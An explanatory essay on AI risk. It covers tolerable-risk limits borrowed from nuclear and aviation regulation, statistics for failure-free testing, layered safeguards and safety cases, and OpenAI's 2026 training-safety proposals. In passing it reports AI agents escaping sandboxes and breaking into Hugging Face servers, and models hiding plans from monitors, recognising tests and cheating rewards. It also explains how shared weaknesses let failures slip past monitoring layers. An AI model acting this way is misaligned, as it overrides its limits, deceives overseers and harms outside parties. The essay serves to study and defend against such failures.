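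Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more serious warning about encryption already in use. It announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, and called this, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official told reporters that the discovery was different from Anthropic's but would not say which companies had made it.

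Eight technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, an internet company that was also among the eight, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". He advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, a newer method that protects much of the web. The government statements didn't name any method. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) said the announcements didn't mean current encryption was broken.

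The two official assessments can both be right, because a threat may be significant for secrets that must last without being immediate for everyone else. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a bank record sent today must stay secret for ten years, and someone learns to break its encryption eight years from now, the record will become readable two years too early. But outsiders can't tell whether this is what the officials meant, because the discovery remains secret. Sabin and Olson point out that the discovery would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

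Breaking RSA would weaken some defenses of AI systems and some attacks on them. Developers rely on public-key cryptography to log in to servers, sign software and exchange the keys that protect model weights in transit, and tamper-evident audit records often depend on it too. But some of the impossibility results also depend on cryptography. The best-known time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, and anyone who can factor that number can open the puzzle quickly. Filters could then read requests hidden this way, at least until attackers found another kind of puzzle.

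Users of encryption can prepare without knowing what the AI companies found. The panel of cryptographers recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break all of them, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme. Cloudflare moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). But the NSA warned that signatures built into firmware and chips may be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the owner would have to replace the hardware.

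## How much risk may remain, and can it be measured?

Nobody can prove that a whole AI system is safe, so anyone who runs one takes on some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Regulators of nuclear power stations and airliners have allowed some residual risk for decades. They limit how often people may die or systems may fail, and operators must show that they stay within those limits.

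### Tolerable and acceptable risks

Britain set out its approach after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1986 the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to debate. HSE's revised guidelines, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), start from the premise that there is no such thing as "nil risk".

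HSE distinguishes accepting a risk from tolerating it. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is, such as the 1 in 10 million yearly chance of being killed by lightning. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible.

Inspectors reject a risk that is too great, whatever its benefits, and require no further precautions if it is small enough. Operators must reduce any risk in between until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE bases its advice to inspectors on how the courts have interpreted this phrase. Since a 1949 coal mine case, a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

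This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a monitoring tool would cut an AI developer's yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, saving an average of $5 million a year. If the tool cost $2 million a year, the developer would clearly have to buy it. At $7 million a year, it would cost more than it saves, but not grossly more, so an inspector would probably still insist on it. At $500 million a year, the developer could refuse.

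Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the limits that hazardous industries now generally use. A worker's yearly risk of death may be at most 1 in 1,000, and that of a member of the public at most 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. HSE chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that people in dangerous jobs such as mining already ran, so the limit came from what society tolerated at the time, not from a theory of what is right. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that HSE later applied the same three regions of risk to other major hazards.

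These limits would be demanding for frontier AI. An accident that killed everyone would add its full probability to each person's yearly risk, so under the public limit all developers together could run at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of it per year. In 2001 HSE also proposed treating the risk of a single accident at an industrial site killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 per year. California's law on frontier models uses a similar number of casualties to define a catastrophe, but sets no limit on its probability.

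### Reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that core damage, in which a reactor overheats and ruins its fuel, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor. With 400 reactors running, that would still allow one case every 25 years.

Engineers can't wait 10,000 years to see how often a reactor core is damaged, so they estimate it by multiplying rates they can measure. Suppose a nuclear power station loses its outside electricity once in 10 years, its emergency generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and staff fail to restore cooling in 1 of 10 such cases. Core damage by this route would happen about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up the rates for all the routes they can think of. Operators have started emergency generators many thousands of times, so they have records for that part of the calculation. AI developers have no comparable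 records for estimating how often a new model will try to disable its monitor, and the next model may behave differently.

Risk estimates can be wrong even when they are based on good records. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so the American goal would allow two cases of core damage. There have been at least five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. Not all of these plants had to meet that goal, and five is a small number. But a tsunami flooded the backup power for all three Fukushima reactors, and anyone who had calculated each reactor's risk separately would have missed this shared cause.

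In aviation, the target is a billion flight hours between catastrophic failures of any one kind. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this target to an objective of fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from faults in aircraft systems. Such faults had previously caused four, about a tenth of all accidents. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, so each kind was allowed a hundredth of the new rate, or one per billion flight hours.

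The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also defines the target in words. Under *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), a failure is "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how manufacturers calculate a failure's average probability per flight hour.

The target for one failure is much stricter than the target for the whole aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours has a 6% chance of happening in that time. But if all 100 possible failures were exactly at that limit, the fleet would have six fatal accidents on average. An AI protocol that sets separate limits for the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have the same problem,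 so it also needs a limit on the total risk. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that even engineers who use such targets for a living often get them wrong.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the coding agent from the first section escapes with probability p in each test run. The chance of seeing no escapes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% when p is above about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 0.05 when n is large. Testers who see no escapes can therefore use about 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

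After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the testers need about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one fails. At one failure in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day would still have 1,000 failures daily.

The table applies the rule to the targets of other industries.

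| Target | Failure-free record needed to show it by counting alone |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: 1 in 1,000 per year | 3,000 years of work |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 per year | 15,000 years at one site |
| Reactor core damage: 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

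A large employer can accumulate 3,000 person-years of work in a few months. A new design cannot accumulate the other records, and all the world's nuclear reactors combined have so far run for less than 30,000 reactor-years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so a manufacturer with 1,000 test machines running day and night would need about 342 years to finish, provided nothing failed and nobody changed the program.

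They also examined the obvious ways around the problem. Programmers can track how the failure rate falls as they fix errors and then extrapolate, but predicting such low rates this way would again require far more data than anyone could collect. Or several teams can write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on, so that one team's mistake does no harm. This helps only if the versions fail on different inputs, and showing that they do would also take an impossible amount of testing.

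Bev Littlewood, who advised HSE on its 1992 guidelines, and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They pointed out that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Aviation regulators therefore mostly avoid assigning software a failure rate. Instead, they set rules for how programmers must specify, review and test the code, with the strictest rules where an error could bring down the aircraft. This works because each line of code has a purpose that a reviewer can check, but nobody can review the weights of a neural network in this way.

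AI developers can run thousands of copies of a system at once, which is an advantage over aircraft makers. Three million short conversations are affordable, but three million long agent runs at $5 each would cost $15 million, and the developer would have to start again after any change that might affect the result. The runs must also resemble real use and be independent of one another. Three million variations on 500 tasks provide much less evidence than three million different tasks, and if the model can recognise tests, the whole count may be worthless.

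Testers can use far fewer runs if they know where failures occur. At OpenAI, the agents that looked for a way out were mostly those with tasks they couldn't solve. If such tasks make up 1% of ordinary use and all escapes happen there, 30,000 runs on impossible tasks without an escape would put the rate for those tasks below 1 in 10,000, and the overall rate below one in a million. That is a hundredth of the runs needed to show the same overall rate by testing across ordinary use, but testers also need a good argument that agents don't escape during the other 99% of tasks.

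### When someone is trying

All these calculations assume that nobody is choosing the inputs to cause a failure. Suppose a filter lets through a forbidden request in 0.1% of independent attempts. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). Lowering that chance to 1% would require a filter that fails only once in 100,000 attempts.

Limiting the number of attempts may be easier than improving the filter. If the developer suspends an account after 10 refused requests of this kind, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1% with the same filter. If he opens 100 accounts, it rises back to 63%. Identity checks may therefore improve security as much as a better filter would, although they inconvenience everyone else.

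Real attackers also learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works, so their attempts improve. The average failure rate over ordinary traffic is therefore nearly irrelevant to misuse. A developer learns more by measuring how many hours skilled testers need to get past the safeguards and how quickly it can detect and fix the weakness they used.

### Three layers and what they share

No single safeguard is good enough, so developers combine several. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI relies on three that reinforce one another. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what the model can reach, and monitoring detects problems so that staff can respond.

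If each of these three layers misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same action in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If instead 5% of each layer's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once, those shared misses make up 0.5% of dangerous actions (5% of 10%). The remaining misses are independent and add 0.086% (0.095^3). In total, about 0.6% of dangerous actions get through, six times as many as in the first case.

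Adding a fourth layer of the same quality, with the same weakness, would lower the total only to 0.51%. If the developer instead kept three layers and halved the shared part, the total would fall to 0.34%. Making the layers more different is usually better than adding another similar one.

Even systems built independently often share weaknesses. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

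AI safeguards may have more in common with each other than those programs did. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a defending model and the model it monitors learned from the same data, they may well have the same blind spots. Many monitors also depend on the model writing down its plans. A model that had learned to hide its plans would both weaken monitoring and appear better aligned in tests.

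AI developers could borrow a rule from the FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988). Under it, aircraft manufacturers should assume that a second failure, noticed or not, can follow the first on the same flight unless they show that the combination is extremely improbable. They have to show that failures are independent before relying on that independence.

A developer can test whether the layers are independent. If one layer misses 10% of attacks, 1,000 out of 10,000 test attacks should get past it. The testers then run those 1,000 against the other two layers. About 10 will get past both if the layers are independent. If 60 did, that would mean the layers share a weakness, and the testers could study those 60 attacks to find it. The test covers only attacks that the testers thought of.

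OpenAI changed its layers of safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network cut off from the outside. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model is in use and needs wider access.

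According to Help Net Security, the new monitoring examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is short compared with the roughly 13 hours the agents needed to take control of servers at Hugging Face, but a faster model would leave less time. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

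### How a safety case works

A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument about whether a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind's staff prepare this kind of argument before a release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases first. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

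A safety case for testing the coding agent could take these steps:

1. The developer states a precise claim. While version 3 of the agent is under test in this environment, the chance that it reaches an outside computer is below 1 in 100,000 per run.
2. It divides the claim by route. The agent could get out through the network filter, through a service that it shares with other systems, or with the help of a person who copies its files.
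3. It gives evidence for each route, such as a mathematical proof about the filter, the results of attacks on the shared service, and records of who can copy files.
4. It lists its assumptions, for instance that nobody connects another cable and that the agent can't alter the logs.
5. Reviewers look for reasons why the argument may be wrong, and the developer answers them or changes the system.
6. Someone with the authority to refuse makes a decision and records which changes would make it invalid.

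If the main claim depends on five separate claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 77% sure of them all (0.95^5), assuming the doubts are unrelated. To be 95% sure of the main claim, the developer must be about 99% sure of each part. The open letter's standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" would therefore be hard for any long argument to meet.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped write templates for several kinds of argument. One, from 2024, is for showing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks easier than a real attack of each kind, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to make it succeed. This argument stops working once models can do the tasks, as the strongest ones now can.

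A 2025 template covers models that may be capable of serious harm and may try to cause it. Its example is an agent inside a company that could try to smuggle out confidential data. A red team builds a version of the agent that does try, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The argument holds only if the red team got the model to try as skilfully as it can, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer allows a margin for error when extrapolating. The advantage is that the argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. Another, more speculative template relies on training models through debates in which they point out each other's mistakes.

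### OpenAI's proposal for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI went further than its earlier frameworks, writing that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of ability.

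The case would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, limit how often a model may recognise tests, and hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to disguise its plans. Developers would also use versions of the model taken from the run to attack their own sandboxes, and would store transcripts where no agent can change them.

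卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would use the document. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. The leaders responsible for the run are judged partly on safety in their performance reviews.

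The individual vetoes are an improvement because one worried executive could stop a run without persuading the others. But all the executives work for the company and will usually want the model to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

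The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases.

### Finding what one hopes to find

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and that they would find more problems if they had to look for ways it could kill someone.

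She had a strong example in the Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case should have identified the danger that fuel could reach a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved and treated the work largely as paperwork.

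AI developers can make the same mistake. A company that has released ten models without a catastrophe will be inclined to assume that the eleventh is safe, even though it may be able to do things the others couldn't. By the time anyone writes the case, the company may also have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model.

OpenAI's written dissent addresses this, as long as the dissenter has enough time, access and protection. A reviewer from outside the company would be better, because she would not have to work with the training team afterwards. Recording in advance which results would invalidate the case would also help. Safety cases are still useful, because without one the same optimistic assumptions would guide the decision, and nobody could read them and object.

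### Who decides what is tolerable

Even a perfect safety case can only show how large a risk is. HSE held that the final judgement about whether to tolerate a risk belongs to the people who bear it, not to experts alone. A dam, for example, endangers the people who live below it, while many of those who benefit live far away. HSE responded by publishing the numbers, inviting comments and leaving the largest questions to elected institutions. An independent regulator then decides individual cases. At the time, the law barred HSE's parent commission, which was partly nominated by industry, from instructing HSE on any particular licence.

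For frontier AI, the developer usually decides how much risk may remain. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, adds safety margins and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as though it had. This is cautious, but the section on accepting risk gives no probability above which a risk would be unacceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it also gives no number for what is sufficient.

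There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with developers, who know their systems best and can release a model gradually to find and fix problems that no test would have found. This has worked for many kinds of software, where most failures are small and reversible. It works badly if the first serious failure is a catastrophe, or if those harmed never agreed to take the risk, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

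OpenAI now agrees in principle that it shouldn't decide alone how far AI may go, and argues that society should decide. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they can still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The company also wants "informed democratic choices" about AI that improves itself without human help, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

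OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A regulator could make the values comparable by using the same secret test for every laboratory, but would still need other tests for reasoning.

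Others want developers to stop until they have shown that their systems are safe. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in September 2026 to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". The Business Times' *Time for trial and error is over* reports that he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

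The British system already allows for a halt, since inspectors refuse any risk that is too great. Both sides could accept that rule and still disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the risk. A nuclear operator must be able to estimate the risk of a meltdown to get a licence, but AI developers may generally carry on even if they can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI has its priorities backwards. In Heelan's account, OpenAI starts from the assumption that training must go ahead and then tries to keep incidents to a minimum. He would require a guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that is hard to give, he considers it the laboratory's problem. thezvi's own view depends on the size of the possible damage. If OpenAI could pay for it and did, he would accept some interference,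 but he thinks unbounded damage may be a very different matter.

Distinguishing harms that can be compensated from those that can't is more useful than applying a single rule to all AI research. A developer can insure itself against liability for a break-in to one company's servers, and a regulator can fine the developer and tighten the rules if the rate of break-ins doesn't fall. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so a developer should have to justify that kind of risk to an outside authority before taking it.
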